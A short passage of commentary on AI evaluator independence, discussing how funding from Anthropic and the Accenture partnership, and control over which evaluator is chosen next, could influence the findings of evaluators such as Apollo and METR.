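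Anthropic has also begun paying an evaluator. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it announced that it and Accenture, a large consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that Anthropic itself thought pooled or government funding would be better. Apollo believes evaluators should receive fair pay, and auditors have long taken fees from the companies they audit. But even a fee that doesn't depend on the findings can influence them if the evaluator hopes for another contract.

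METR has that problem with access rather than money. The letter's fourth condition might protect METR from a lawsuit or a sudden loss of funding after a harsh report. But retaliation would be much harder to prove if Anthropic let an assessment finish and then chose a different evaluator for the next one.
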